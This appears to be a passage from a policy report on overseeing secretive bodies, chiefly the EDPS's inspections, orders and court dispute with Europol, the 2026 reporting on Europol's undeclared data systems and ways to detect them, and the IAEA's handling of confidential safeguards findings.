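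German law restricts what intelligence overseers can share even within the country. The federal panel may send an appointed expert's report to the committees that oversee intelligence in the German states, or to a parliamentary inquiry, but if the report contains classified information, the office that supplied that information must consent. If the same rule applied across borders, a government could stop its legislators from warning those of another country. A treaty could avoid this by naming the national committees in advance as permitted recipients of each other's reports. Allies might accept such a treaty, but rivals almost certainly would not.

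Without that permission, committees can still agree on a common list of questions, put them to their own governments in the same month and publish whatever answers they are allowed to. These might include the date on which each government learned of a failed test, or whether it received the full results. If one government says that the project told all its members in March and another says that it heard nothing until June, somebody has withheld information or is wrong. Both committees would then know what to ask next, without having shown each other any classified material.

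## Inspecting the agency's systems and ordering changes: the EDPS and Europol

When two national committees receive conflicting answers about Europol, the EDPS can enter the agency's offices to find out which is right, but the committees cannot. The EDPS can also order Europol to delete data or stop using a system, which no parliamentary body can do. These powers cover only personal data, but most of Europol's work is handling such data.

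### Access, entry and prior consultation

Article 43 of the Europol Regulation, as amended (Eurlexa, 2022), entitles the EDPS to access all personal data at Europol and any other information it needs for an inquiry. EDPS staff may enter any premises where they have reasonable grounds to presume that Europol is carrying out its work. The EDPS can begin an inquiry without a complaint, and its staff must keep what they learn confidential.

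The article makes no exception for material whose supplier objects. That wording does not guarantee access, since the Ombudsman's statute also looked sufficient until the United States refused consent. However, the EDPS did inspect Europol's bank-data checks in 2019.

When a case concerns data from member states, the EDPS must first consult those states' data protection authorities and give them between one and three months to reply. If it intends to reject an authority's view, it must explain why and submit the matter to the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities and the EDPS sit. Consulting the national authorities is sensible because they may know of lawful reasons for collecting the data, but a serious breach could continue for weeks while the EDPS waits.

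The EDPS can also influence a system before Europol starts using it. Europol must consult the EDPS before starting a new type of processing that would put people's rights at high risk. If the EDPS does not give written advice within the legal time limit, Europol may go ahead. Europol may even start before the time limit expires if the processing is particularly urgent and necessary to counter an immediate threat of crime or protect someone's vital interests, but it must later adjust the processing to follow the EDPS's advice.

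Europol's data protection officer helps to judge whether a case is that urgent. The officer has access to all of the agency's data and premises, and must take an unresolved breach to the Executive Director, then to the Management Board and finally to the EDPS. The board cannot dismiss the officer without the EDPS's consent. The EDPS can therefore learn about problems from someone inside the agency with full access, provided that the officer knows about the system.

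### The inspection of July 2025

The EDPS announced its 2025 inspection by letter on 12 May and sent inspectors to Europol's headquarters on 2 and 3 July, according to the EDPS's *Executive summary* of the results. Seven weeks' notice lets an agency assemble the right staff and documents, but also gives it time to fix problems before inspectors arrive. Inspectors could not cover all of Europol's systems in two days, so the EDPS chose four subjects based on recent developments at the agency and the risks to people's rights: Europol's use of the Schengen Information System (a shared European database of police and border alerts), facial recognition, transfers of data outside the EU, and exchanges with private companies.

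The most worrying findings concerned facial recognition. Europol's software compares a picture of a face with stored images and shows the user a list of likely candidates. Trained reviewers then examine the candidates and check each other's work, and the inspectors found no particular problem with this step. But the software always returned 50 candidates. The EDPS had already recommended a minimum match score, a cap on the length of the list, or both. Without such limits, a search for someone who is not in the database returns 50 wrong candidates.

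The logs recorded neither the match scores nor the order in which the software presented the candidates. If Europol identified the wrong person, a later reviewer could not tell from the logs whether the user had picked the first face on the list or the fortieth. By default, the system also kept only the last 250,000 log entries instead of three years' worth, so if it generated more than about 228 entries a day, the oldest would be lost too early. Europol also could not produce logs showing that it had deleted facial images when their retention period ended.

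Europol was also still using an older system alongside the new one while it moved images across, so it was generating leads with an outdated model and with pictures that did not meet its current quality requirements. These findings do not prove that Europol misidentified anyone, but an inspector who cannot reconstruct past searches has little chance of finding out whether it did. An overseer should therefore test the logs before relying on them.

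The other findings were mixed:

- Searches of the Schengen database raised no significant concerns, but Europol lacked the resources to monitor its own use proactively.
- Europol's definition of a "transfer" was too narrow, because it left out direct access to its databases. Staff also lacked concrete guidance on weighing individual rights against public interests.
- Retention periods for some data from private companies were unclear, and Europol did not report exhaustively to its Management Board on these exchanges.

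The weak reporting to the board also matters to the JPSG, which cannot independently fill gaps in what Europol tells it about these exchanges.

The EDPS made 29 recommendations, but its summary gives no deadlines for carrying them out, and the name of the facial recognition software is blacked out. According to *2025 Europol Inspection* (2026), the EDPS published the summary on 23 April 2026, almost ten months after the visit. The JPSG's members therefore had no published findings to question Europol about when they met in November 2025.

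### Large datasets, 2019 to 2023

The EDPS's longest dispute with Europol concerned data about people with no known connection to crime. Europol may normally process personal data only if it can place the person in a category listed in the Regulation, such as suspect, associate, victim, witness or informant. But police who seize a phone or a server get data on everyone its owner dealt with. National forces sent Europol very large collections of this kind, and Europol kept them without working out which category each person belonged to.

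In 2019 the EDPS opened an inquiry on its own initiative, and in September 2020 it admonished Europol. An admonishment records a breach but does not require the agency to delete anything. The Verge's *Europol ordered to delete petabytes of data not clearly linked to crime* described a huge store of personal data that Europol had gathered from national police over six years.

On 3 January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to delete data, and it published the decision a week later. The order gave Europol six months to sort each new dataset and required it to erase whatever it had not sorted by then. Europol had 12 months to comply for datasets it already held. Europol read the Regulation differently and believed it could keep unsorted data for three years.

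Legislators then settled the disagreement largely in Europol's favour. The amended Regulation (Council of the EU, 2022) took effect on 28 June 2022, about six months before the deadline for the older data. It allows Europol up to 18 months to sort new data, and up to three years in justified cases. Europol may also analyse unsorted data when necessary to support a specific criminal investigation.

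Two transitional articles dealt with data that Europol already held. Article 74b let Europol continue sorting the data for up to 18 months after receiving them, or for up to three years with the EDPS's permission. Article 74a let a state keep its data in use if it confirmed within three months that it was authorised to process them in an ongoing investigation and asked Europol to support that investigation. Europol also had to conclude that it could not support the investigation without the unsorted data.

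The order would have allowed Europol to go on sorting a dataset received in January 2021 until January 2023. Article 74b set a limit of July 2022, or January 2024 if the EDPS agreed, so the new time limits could be stricter than the order. They did not help with data received before late June 2019, because the three-year maximum had already passed. Europol could keep the oldest data under Article 74a, but this depended on the states that had supplied them.

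Under the amendment, if a state did not make the necessary request, Europol generally had to delete the data within four months, unless it was still entitled to sort them. But if Europol kept unsorted data for an investigation, it did not have to send the EDPS its reasons until its support for the investigation ended, when it was too late for the EDPS to prevent the analysis.

In a statement that June, the EDPS (2022) warned that the amendment would make its order ineffective. It also expected Europol to consult it formally on the Management Board's decisions implementing the new rules. These decisions soon caused a second dispute. The EDPS wrote to Europol's director and board chair on 15 July, then to the chair of Parliament's civil liberties committee on 19 July and 12 September. Europol wrote to the committee in August, and its board wrote to Parliament's President on 15 September.

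Berthélémy (2022) asked Parliament for the correspondence in *EDPS Letters to Parliament on Europol's Procedural Violations* and received it. The request's title suggests that the complaint was about how the board had adopted the decisions. Article 43 allows the EDPS to refer a matter to Parliament, the Council or the Commission. Its letters in this case were public, so outsiders could follow the dispute without seeing any police data.

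### The court challenge

The EDPS sued on 16 September 2022, asking the EU courts to annul Articles 74a and 74b, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*. ITPro's *EU watchdog fights against rules permitting Europol's ‘unlawful’ data practices* quotes the EDPS's two reasons: people need legal certainty about how police handle their data, and legislators should not be able to "move the goalposts" after an independent supervisor has enforced the rules.

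The General Court dismissed the case on 6 September 2023 without deciding whether the two articles were lawful. It held that they did not directly affect the EDPS, as Agence Europe's *Protection of personal data, General Court of EU dismisses as inadmissible* reports. The EU treaties let member states, Parliament, the Council and the Commission challenge a law without showing that it affects them directly. A summary of the order on vLex explains that the EDPS does not have this privilege. Parliament and the Council had just adopted this law and many governments wanted it, so any challenge would probably have to come from individuals, few of whom know that Europol holds their data.

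The EDPS was still defending its legal standing before the Court of Justice in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so anyone relying on the 2023 order should check for a later ruling.

Legislators can fairly answer part of the EDPS's complaint by saying that a supervisor applies the law, and that elected politicians may change the six-month limit if they consider it too short. This argument justifies new rules for new data much better than it justifies keeping data already under a deletion order. An agency that expects legislators to intervene has less reason to obey the next order on time. A treaty for a new international body could reduce this problem by stating that a change in the rules does not cancel an existing order unless a court agrees.

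Reappointment is another weak point in the EDPS's independence. Parliament and the Council appoint the Supervisor for a five-year term. Wojciech Wiewiórowski's term began in December 2019, and the selection for the next one was still under way in 2025, so the two institutions he had sued would decide whether he could stay. A non-renewable term would remove the pressure that reappointment creates.

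### Is there nothing between a reprimand and a ban?

In May 2026 Wiewiórowski asked Parliament's civil liberties committee for a wider range of sanctions. He said he had no option between admonishing an agency and ordering it to stop processing data, which "might be really dangerous for security in Europe". Computer Weekly also reports that he confirmed the 2020 admonishment and the 2022 order were connected with the undeclared systems that journalists had just described.

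Article 43 contains measures in between. The table shows how the main ones could apply to problems like those the inspectors found in 2025. The examples are hypothetical, since the EDPS responded to that inspection with recommendations.

| Measure | Introduced | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or admonishment | 2016 | Put on record that Europol was slow to replace old software |
| Order to comply in a set way by a set date | 2022 | Make Europol log match scores from a given day |
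| Order to correct, restrict or erase data | 2016 | Remove facial images kept past their time limit |
| Suspension of data flows to one recipient | 2022 | Stop unlawful transfers to one country |
| Temporary or permanent ban | 2016 | Switch off the older facial recognition system |
| Fine | 2022 | Penalise Europol for disobeying an order |

A ban can also be limited to one operation and a short period, so it need not endanger investigations across Europe. The European Commission clearly thinks the intermediate powers exist. Its June 2026 proposal on data protection rules for EU bodies gives compliance orders, suspensions of data flows and fines as examples of powers that have applied to Europol since 2022. Europol's *External supervision by the EDPS* still lists only the older powers, so an overseer should read the amended law rather than the agency's summary.

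Wiewiórowski's description fits the earlier law much better. When it published the deletion order in January 2022, the EDPS (2022) explained that it could not fine Europol. It now can, but only if Europol disobeys certain orders. If Europol breaks the rules for years but complies once caught, it pays no fine, and Article 43 provides no penalty for the managers responsible.

Larger fines would not necessarily solve this. Europol would pay them out of public money, and the police forces it serves might feel the loss more than its managers. The Commission's proposal describes fines as a last resort and would bring them under Article 66 of the general data protection regulation for EU bodies. That article caps fines for the more serious breaches at €50,000 per breach and €500,000 a year, which is about 0.2% of Europol's 2025 budget.

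The gap is therefore smaller than the one Wiewiórowski described. The EDPS cannot penalise a breach that Europol has since corrected. It may also hesitate to issue a strong order when governments could accuse it of obstructing the police, and more legal powers would do little to change that. The EDPS's annual report must include statistics on its use of each power over Europol, and Parliament should check how often it has used the orders added in 2022 before creating new ones.

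### The case that strict limits hamper investigations

Europol and several governments think that the EDPS's approach already burdens investigators too much. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), a review of the 2022 amendment, sets out their argument. Examining a single phone can take up to three days, and police may seize hundreds in one investigation. In the case against EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, investigators analysed millions of messages between criminals.

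Their best argument is practical. Europol is supposed to establish whether someone is a suspect, a victim or a bystander before it analyses that person's data, but it may only be able to find out by analysing the data. A short deadline could force it to delete a message that would prove important a year later, when another country arrested the sender.

Six member states complained of the work of sorting people into categories. Five raised concerns that Europol and its board, under the EDPS's guidance, were applying the data protection rules too cautiously. Four objected to the time and cost of risk assessments and prior consultation, which Europol carries out by default. In 2023 Europol had the equivalent of 25 full-time staff responding to data protection supervision, 16 of them working on the EDPS's requirements.

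The Commission's figures support this case only in part. Those 16 posts were a little over 1% of Europol's staff. Member states sent 653 unsorted contributions in 2023 and 597 in 2024, less than 1% of the contributions that Europol accepted from them. That share may understate the problem, because one contribution can contain terabytes of data. But Europol always finished sorting within 18 months, half the three years that legislators had allowed. The review does not include how often it finished within six months, the limit that the EDPS had set, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the order was unworkable.

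There is also little evidence of benefits. Member states could not quantify the effect of the new powers on investigations, so they offered examples, including the encrypted networks EncroChat and Sky ECC. Police broke into both networks before the 2022 amendment, so these cases cannot show that investigators needed the new rules to succeed, although the rules may well have helped with later analysis.

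The European Commission found no evidence that the new powers had harmed people's rights, though it acknowledged that Europol had so far made limited use of them. Europol used the power to analyse unsorted data for a specific investigation only once in 2024. The Commission also noted that Europol's fundamental rights officer received no complaints in his first two years, which is weak reassurance when the processing is secret. The Commission finished its review before the EDPS published its 2025 inspection findings and before journalists reported on the undeclared systems.

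Seven member states said that the data protection rules help information flow because they increase trust. This is evidence against the claim that close supervision always makes suppliers withhold information. The review gives good reasons to allow more than six months for some very large seizures, but it does not identify an investigation that failed because of the EDPS.

### The opinions of August 2026

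The EDPS issued two opinions on the Commission's plans in August 2026, one of them on the proposed Europol law. It supports the aim of strengthening Europol's help to national police but fears the open-ended storage of bystanders' data, a concern that also lay behind its 2022 order. "We cannot sacrifice fundamental rights in pursuit of security," Wiewiórowski said, as Eunews (2026) reported.

The EDPS wants the law itself to set minimum safeguards and provide for effective enforcement. According to The Brussels Times, it also advised on how to supervise Europol staff who process data inside member states. The issue is pressing because Europol plans to open support offices, and inspectors could then no longer examine all of its work from The Hague.

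EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, is more hostile. In *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight*, it objects that Europol could start sensitive processing without the EDPS's approval if Europol considered the work urgent or if the EDPS took more than two months to answer. The present law already allows Europol to start in both situations, though it defines urgency narrowly, so legislators should compare the conditions in the old and new texts. EDRi's more serious complaint is that some oversight would pass from the EDPS to Europol's data protection officer, who can demand that the director correct a breach but cannot order a ban or a fine.

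The other opinion, the EDPS's *Opinion of European Data Protection Supervisor* (2026), concerns the general data protection rules for EU bodies. The Commission wants to move the EDPS's powers over Europol into those rules, so that the same powers apply to other police and justice agencies. According to The Brussels Times, the EDPS asked legislators in this opinion to make clear that it can order compliance whenever it finds an infringement and impose interim measures in urgent cases. The request for interim measures deserves support, because the EDPS may otherwise have to wait a month or more for national authorities' views while a breach continues.

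Another change in the Commission's draft could leave the EDPS knowing less about data breaches. Agencies would have to report a personal data breach only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Reporting fewer minor breaches would save time on both sides, but the agency would decide which breaches were minor. The EDPS could partly compensate by checking a sample of the unreported breaches in the register that Europol's data protection officer must keep.

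The EDPS also asked for more staff and money to match the agencies' expanding work. The Commission's draft lists no budgetary implications.

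## Finding systems that the agency has not declared

Even with a broad right of access, EDPS inspectors have to ask for a particular database or server, so somebody has to tell them that it exists. Otherwise, they can inspect only the systems that the agency itself has listed. Hiring more staff would not by itself solve this problem.

Europol is the best-documented example. *They protect the law while breaking it*, by Fotiadis, Zandonini and colleagues (Computer Weekly, May 2026), describes how the agency analysed police data outside its controlled systems for years. CORRECTIV and Solomon published partner versions of the investigation under the same title in 2026, with some different details. The reporters used internal documents released under freedom of information rules, leaked emails, and interviews with former officials who would speak only anonymously.

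### How a forensic store became the main workplace

Europol has helped national police with computer forensics since 2002, according to the EDPS (2020). In 2012 it set up the Computer Forensic Network (CFN) for files that its ordinary systems could not take because they were too large, had an unusual format or might carry malware from a seized device. The risk of infecting the main database was a good reason for a separate network. Staff were to store and filter the material there and link it to specific investigations.

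The CFN grew after the attacks in Paris in November 2015, which killed 130 people. Europol set up a task force, and national police sent it large volumes of phone records, intelligence reports and travel data. Much of this went into the CFN, including phone logs of people who happened to be near the Bataclan, the concert hall that the terrorists attacked. A project with the American company Palantir, which was meant to give analysts an alternative platform, collapsed in 2017.

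Officially, Europol's cybercrime centre and its IT department ran the CFN together. Five former officials told the reporters the cybercrime centre had taken it over in practice. Former officials also said operational staff had installed extra computing and storage capacity outside regular procedures.

On 15 February 2019 Daniel Drewer, Europol's data protection officer, sent a five-page report to the three deputy directors. He had found 99% of the agency's operational data in the CFN, without basic safeguards, and wrote that the network had become "the environment of choice for all possible forms of crime analysis". Many users appeared to have administrator rights. Only the Paris task force had consulted his office about using the CFN for non-forensic work. Drewer warned that the EDPS might ban the processing, which could nearly shut down Europol's operations. Security assessors later listed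 32 problems, nine of them severe, and thought that Europol would have to build a new system.

Catherine De Bolle, then Executive Director, informed the EDPS on 1 April 2019, about six weeks after Drewer's report. The inquiry that followed led to the EDPS's admonishment in 2020 and its deletion order in 2022. The public dispute was mostly about how long Europol kept data, and the security failures got little attention. In late 2023 the EDPS still could not always tell whether anyone had opened or changed a particular person's data.

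Steven Murdoch, a professor of security engineering at University College London, told Fotiadis and colleagues that unauthorised changes could make such data worthless as evidence in court. The investigation reports no case of this, but one would be hard to find because the logs are so poor.

### What three numbers could have told an overseer

By 2019 the CFN held at least two petabytes (2,000 terabytes), which Fotiadis and colleagues put at almost 420 times the size of Europol's main database for non-forensic work. The main database therefore held roughly 4.8 terabytes, and the CFN had about 99.8% of the combined total, close to Drewer's 99%. CORRECTIV compares the CFN with Europol's "official criminal databases" in the plural, so an overseer would first want to know which systems the ratio includes.

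The ratio would have justified a question, but it does not prove misuse. A copy of one seized laptop can take up more space than thousands of typed entries about suspects, so any forensic store will be much larger than an ordinary police database.

Drewer's count of records is better evidence because it removes most of the distortion from file size. In the investigations he sampled, the CFN held nearly 25 million records and the main system 1.2 million, so fewer than one record in 20 was in the system with the proper controls. However, he had time to check only some investigations, and a "record" may not mean quite the same thing in both places. He also examined the variety of files on the CFN, which suggested that analysts were doing much more there than unpacking seized devices.

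An overseer could have asked for the size of every data store in 2016 and again in 2017. The agency could have given both figures without identifying an informant or getting consent from whoever supplied the data. A jump after the Paris attacks would have been a reason to send inspectors. The JPSG could ask the same question in a public meeting today.

Journalists eventually got Drewer's report through a freedom of information request. Members of the JPSG might have obtained it too, but only if they had known it existed.

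### The "Pressure Cooker"

A second system was harder to find. Europol's Internet Referral Unit, which deals with terrorist material online, had set up its own environment for collecting data from the open internet, called the Internet Facing Operational Environment (IFOE). The IT department was planning an official system with the same name. In 2019, the head of the unit asked for urgent technical support. An IT official refused, explaining in an email that the unit's version was "an environment prepared in emergency mode" under a "Pressure Cooker agreement" and that the unit managed it entirely.

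On 5 October 2022 another employee warned senior officials by email that regulators might soon become aware of the "irregular situation". The employee wrote that the IT department had asked several times to replace the Pressure Cooker with a properly designed system, but that other projects had usually taken priority.

The EDPS told the reporters that nobody had made it aware of the Pressure Cooker during the inquiry that began in April 2019. It first came across the term in Europol's IT work plan for 2022, where it was shorthand for a proposed interim system. The shared name would have made the unofficial system easy to miss, since an inspector who asked about the IFOE could have received an accurate answer about the official project.

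A former senior official also told Solomon that when the EDPS investigated Europol's handling of a Dutch activist's data in 2022, it examined the formal databases but not the Pressure Cooker, through which the data had passed. The official also said that when Europol consulted the EDPS in October 2025 about a future "Quick Response Area" for internet data, it was really trying to make the Pressure Cooker official. The EDPS reviewed the plan as Europol presented it and warned in February 2026 that even this version could become "a full-fledged parallel environment".

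### Europol's denial

Europol calls the allegation that it hid systems "a misrepresentation of the facts". The table lists the main claims, the evidence for each, and Europol's answers.

| Claim | Evidence | Europol's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The CFN held 99% of operational data without basic safeguards | Drewer's report, released on request | A policy from 2012 had rules on access and logging |
| The CFN had 32 security problems | Internal assessment, released on request | Europol has been working to replace the CFN since 2019 |
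| The cybercrime centre took over the CFN | Five anonymous former officials | Under the policy, two departments managed it jointly |
| Staff added storage outside normal procedures | Anonymous former officials | The CFN was part of a regulated environment |
| The Pressure Cooker ran outside the IT department's control | Leaked emails | The name simply means the IFOE, which is lawful |
| The EDPS did not hear of the Pressure Cooker during its inquiry | The EDPS's statement | Europol reported its systems transparently |
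| The EDPS missed the Pressure Cooker in the activist's case | An anonymous former official | Europol denies hiding any system |
| The 2025 plan was the Pressure Cooker under a new name | An anonymous former official | Europol was modernising parts of the IFOE |

Europol says it kept the EDPS informed about the CFN, and it has a reasonable case for the period after April 2019. Its director reported the problem to the EDPS. She and Drewer then had what Europol describes as a very constructive meeting with Giovanni Buttarelli, who headed the EDPS at the time. The EDPS decision also lists staff meetings with Europol in December 2019 and January 2020, which fits Europol's claim.

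The denial is much weaker for the years before that. Europol says that "all relevant stakeholders" knew the 2012 policy, but these may not have included outside supervisors. A rule about logging is also not proof that anyone kept proper logs, and the agency's own assessors found the logs inadequate.

The emails are hard to reconcile with Europol's account of the Pressure Cooker. In 2019 the agency's IT staff distinguished the official IFOE from the unit's version, and the employee who wrote in 2022 mentioned the Pressure Cooker and the IFOE separately. Whoever wrote the 2022 work plan may simply have used one label for both without noticing that it concealed anything. The documents support the claim that a system ran outside the IT department's control without the EDPS's knowledge, but they do not establish that Europol's leaders decided to conceal it. At least one email about it reached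 the deputy directors, but CORRECTIV could not determine how much the executive directors knew. Rob Wainwright, who led Europol until 2018, recalled no specific discussions of the matter, and De Bolle declined an interview.

### What followed in 2026

In February 2026, three months before the investigation appeared, the EDPS told the JPSG that it would stop monitoring the CFN. Europol had not carried out 15 of the EDPS's 150 recommendations. The EDPS described the remaining issues, which included core security safeguards, as particularly important. Members of the JPSG therefore knew that work was unfinished, even if they had not seen the underlying documents.

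After publication, Wiewiórowski told Parliament's civil liberties committee that the reporting contained new accusations, which the EDPS would follow up. Özlem Alev Demirel of the Left group wanted to halt plans to enlarge Europol. Computer Weekly reported that Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, asked the agency and the Commission for detailed explanations and complained that Parliament had once again learned of a problem from journalists. Nineteen MEPs later wrote to the Commission to demand robust and enforceable oversight, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs urge European Commission to take action over Europol shadow IT*.

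The Commission went ahead with its proposal for a larger Europol, publishing it seven weeks after the investigation. It had gathered the evidence for the proposal between July 2025 and February 2026, before the reporters' findings were public (European Commission, 2026).

In July Front-Lex, a group that campaigns on migration, asked the EDPS to ban any Europol processing that breaks EU law, as Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026) reported. The complaint concerns three activists and alleges that Europol hid data from the EDPS.

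*Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026), published on the news site Nexus Europa in November, reported that the EDPS had opened a fact-finding investigation into both systems. Europol rejected the allegations. The report is second-hand and the EDPS does not appear to have announced the investigation, so anyone relying on it would need to ask the EDPS to confirm the investigation's scope. The EDPS conducts investigations in phases (EDPS, 2023), and fact-finding need not lead to an order. Later in November, the Court of Justice dismissed the EDPS's appeal over the 2022 law that had superseded its deletion order, according to *Tribunal de Justicia de la UE rechaza recurso contra la reforma* (ABC Color, 2026).

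### Lists, disks and invoices

The EDPS could require Europol to list every environment that holds personal data, with its location, owner, purpose, size and date of first use. The CFN would presumably have appeared on the list, because it had an official policy. But the list would have shown the change in the CFN's use only if somebody had updated the size and purpose every year.

The Internet Referral Unit might have left the Pressure Cooker off a list of its systems or entered it as the IFOE. The IT department also knew about it by 2019, so the EDPS should ask each department for a separate list and investigate the differences. Inspectors should also identify systems by their hardware and network addresses, since names can mislead. They can then scan the network for undeclared machines, though a scan will miss equipment on a separate internet connection.

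Auditors can check the agency's list of systems by adding up the storage those systems need, allowing for backups and spare disks, and comparing the total with what the agency has installed. If Europol had declared only its main database, the missing 2,000 terabytes would have been obvious. But the totals would have matched if it had declared the CFN as a forensic store, so auditors also need to ask what staff do with the data. Overseers of an AI project could make a similar comparison with compute logs.

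Someone has to count the equipment, because purchase records may not include capacity that staff installed outside normal procedures, and disks are cheap enough to go unnoticed in a large agency's accounts. No one has published a figure for the size of the Pressure Cooker, and a small system could easily fall within the margin of error. Invoices for internet connections, outside hosting or data-collection software would have been a better way to look for it.

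The easiest check is probably to read the IT department's refused requests and postponed projects. The Internet Referral Unit had asked for support and been turned down, and the IT department had repeatedly proposed a replacement. A written record of either could have led an inspector to the Pressure Cooker years before the press found it. The collapse of the Palantir project should also have prompted somebody to ask what analysts were using instead.

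### Logs and surprise visits

An ordinary log is of little use if the people it records can edit it. Peter Sommer, a digital forensics expert whom Fotiadis and colleagues consulted, pointed out that administrators can alter or delete log files as well as data. One solution is to give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later code too. An overseer that receives the latest code each day and stores it elsewhere can detect the change.

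Such a log would have let the EDPS establish who had opened or changed files in the CFN, which it could still only infer in 2023. It would not have revealed a system that had no log, and people who build an unofficial environment are unlikely to connect it to their supervisor's records. The agency should therefore also log data at the points it must pass through, such as when a file arrives from a national police force or moves to another network. Those entries would have shown how much data was going into the CFN. The Pressure Cooker collected its data directly from the internet, so only a log of that connection could have detected it.

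Visits without notice address a different weakness, which is that an agency can prepare for an inspection it knows is coming. A former senior official told the reporters that an EDPS inspection was "a polite conversation" rather than a raid in which experts seize servers. This is only one former insider's description, and the EDPS's detailed findings on facial recognition in 2025 suggest that some inspections go further. Still, Europol had weeks to prepare for that visit.

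Two petabytes of data would have been difficult to hide from technicians who arrived unannounced, but the visit alone would not have shown that analysts were misusing a legitimate forensic network. To discover that, the technicians could have sat beside an analyst during ordinary work and noted every system the analyst opened. Doing the same in the Internet Referral Unit would have had a good chance of revealing the Pressure Cooker. Inspectors could also choose a file that a national force had sent and ask to see every copy of it. This test suits the CFN better than the Pressure Cooker, because Europol collects online material itself.

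Surprise visits interrupt live investigations, and governments may object to inspectors watching analysts handle the governments' data. The EDPS could limit the visits to a few each year and send vetted staff. The number should vary from year to year, because the visits would lose some of their deterrent effect if Europol could work out when the year's visits were over.

### People who already know

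An internal officer's report brought the CFN to light. Drewer had access and understood the law, but he wrote the report more than three years after the Paris attacks. It went to the deputy directors, and the EDPS learned of the findings only when the director passed them on. Europol could shorten that delay by sending the EDPS any report of a serious breach on the day managers receive it. The published documents do not show whether Drewer knew about the Pressure Cooker. An internal officer, like an outside inspector, can miss a system if operational staff do not consult him.

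Such officers also need protection. In May 2026 Wiewiórowski, presenting the EDPS annual report, told MEPs that two EU bodies had dismissed their data protection officers without the EDPS's consent, which the law requires. These dismissals are a strong reason to be careful about moving supervision from the EDPS to Europol's own officer, which EDRi says the new Europol law would do.

Other employees knew about the Pressure Cooker by 2019. Their warnings stayed inside the agency, and some of their former colleagues eventually went to the press. Protected disclosure would have given them another option. It allows employees to report suspected wrongdoing to an authorised recipient, and the law forbids their employer to punish them for it. Of the methods here, this would probably have found the Pressure Cooker earliest. It could also have exposed the CFN before 2019, if staff had realised that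 its use was unlawful.

For employees to report an undeclared system at a secret agency, the law must name a recipient who may receive classified information and police files. Otherwise, an employee may commit an offence by explaining the problem. The law should protect employees' security clearances as well as their jobs, because an analyst who loses clearance can no longer do the work. An overseer should check whether Europol's staff rules let employees go directly to the EDPS, and whether they must first warn the managers they suspect.

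Managers can reasonably object that some disclosures will be mistaken or malicious. The IT department and the Internet Referral Unit were arguing over who controlled a system, and people on either side of such a dispute may exaggerate. The EDPS should therefore treat a disclosure as a lead and check it on site. That check is much quicker if an employee can say which server to look at and how long it has been running.

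## Reporting findings drawn from confidential evidence: the IAEA

When the IAEA finds signs of undeclared nuclear material in a country, it has to convince governments without showing them most of the evidence. The Agency keeps inspectors' notes, laboratory results and photographs confidential, so governments and the public get only summaries, and they need some way to judge whether those summaries are fair.

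### The confidentiality rules

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. INFCIRC/153, the model for the safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons conclude under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), sets more detailed rules. Under paragraph 5, the Agency may not publish what it learns while carrying out an agreement, or pass it to any state, organisation or person. It may give the Board specific information about a state only as far as the Agency's duties require. It may publish summarised information about the nuclear material under safeguards only if the Board decides to do so and the states directly concerned agree.

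That last condition is in one way stricter than originator control, because a state can object to publishing facts that inspectors established for themselves.

Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. In return, Article 15 of the model protocol requires the Agency to keep a strict system for protecting secrets. The system must include rules on handling information, conditions of employment for staff and procedures for suspected breaches. The Board approves it and reviews it periodically. A state may also ask for managed access, which allows it, for example, to cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

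### From a sample to a public report

A finding loses detail at almost every stage between the site and the public. Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse district near Tehran that Iran had not declared as a nuclear site, and laboratories found uranium particles in them. Specialists in the Agency's Department of Safeguards then evaluated these results together with Iran's declarations, satellite images and information from other governments. Such an evaluation reduces many measurements to an interpretation supported by selected evidence.

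Some of that evidence appears in Iran's reply to a May 2025 report. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces the reply. The Agency had matched particles from Turquzabad with material at a Tehran laboratory. It had also concluded, citing a satellite image, that containers had come to Turquzabad from Varamin, another undeclared site. Iran called the image poor and blamed saboteurs for the particles.

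The Director General's report to the Board goes through several drafts, and the final text omits some technical details. In a public explanation of the process, the IAEA (2009) set two conditions for using information from other governments. Its staff must have checked and corroborated the information, and the supplier must have agreed that the Agency may share it with the country concerned.

All member states receive the report as a restricted Board document. Officials then hold a technical briefing for member states only, where they explain the details and answer questions. The briefing fills in some of what the report left out, but only for diplomats who know what to ask, and the public gets no record of it.

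Finally, the Board may derestrict the report so that anyone can read it. It derestricted the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 12 November 2025, after eight days. News reports usually mention that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks of June 2025. But according to a footnote in the report, the Agency had verified 432.9 kg of it, so the other 8 kg was an estimate.

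It is unclear how this practice fits the consent rule in paragraph 5. The cover of the November report records that the Board derestricted it, but not whether Iran agreed. The Board may regard its own documents as separate from the summaries that paragraph 5 describes. A treaty for a new inspectorate should settle in advance whether publishing such reports requires the inspected state's consent, since a state under suspicion has strong reason to refuse.

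### What the Director General chooses to report

The Board's rules oblige the Director General to raise urgently any fact that may require its intervention. Otherwise they largely let the Director General decide what to report, according to the nuclear policy analyst Hibbs (2011) in *Reporting to the Board of Governors*. That year Director General Yukiya Amano included in a report on North Korea an American scientist's account of an enrichment plant he had seen there. Inspectors had not verified his account. Yet when Arab states had asked for a report on Israel's nuclear capabilities, the Secretariat had refused to use unofficial claims, and Amano's report was perfunctory. The difference may have been justified, since North Korean officials had themselves shown the scientist the plant, but governors could reasonably ask whether the same standard applied to both countries.

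Delay is harder to judge, because intelligence from a rival government needs careful checking and outsiders cannot tell slow checking from reluctance to publish. The Agency issued its 2009 explanation after reports that it was withholding information on Iran. It said it had no other information that had completed its checks, but this left open how much it held that had not completed them. In November 2011 Amano described possible Iranian weapons work in far more detail than before, drawing partly on documents the Agency had held since 2005.

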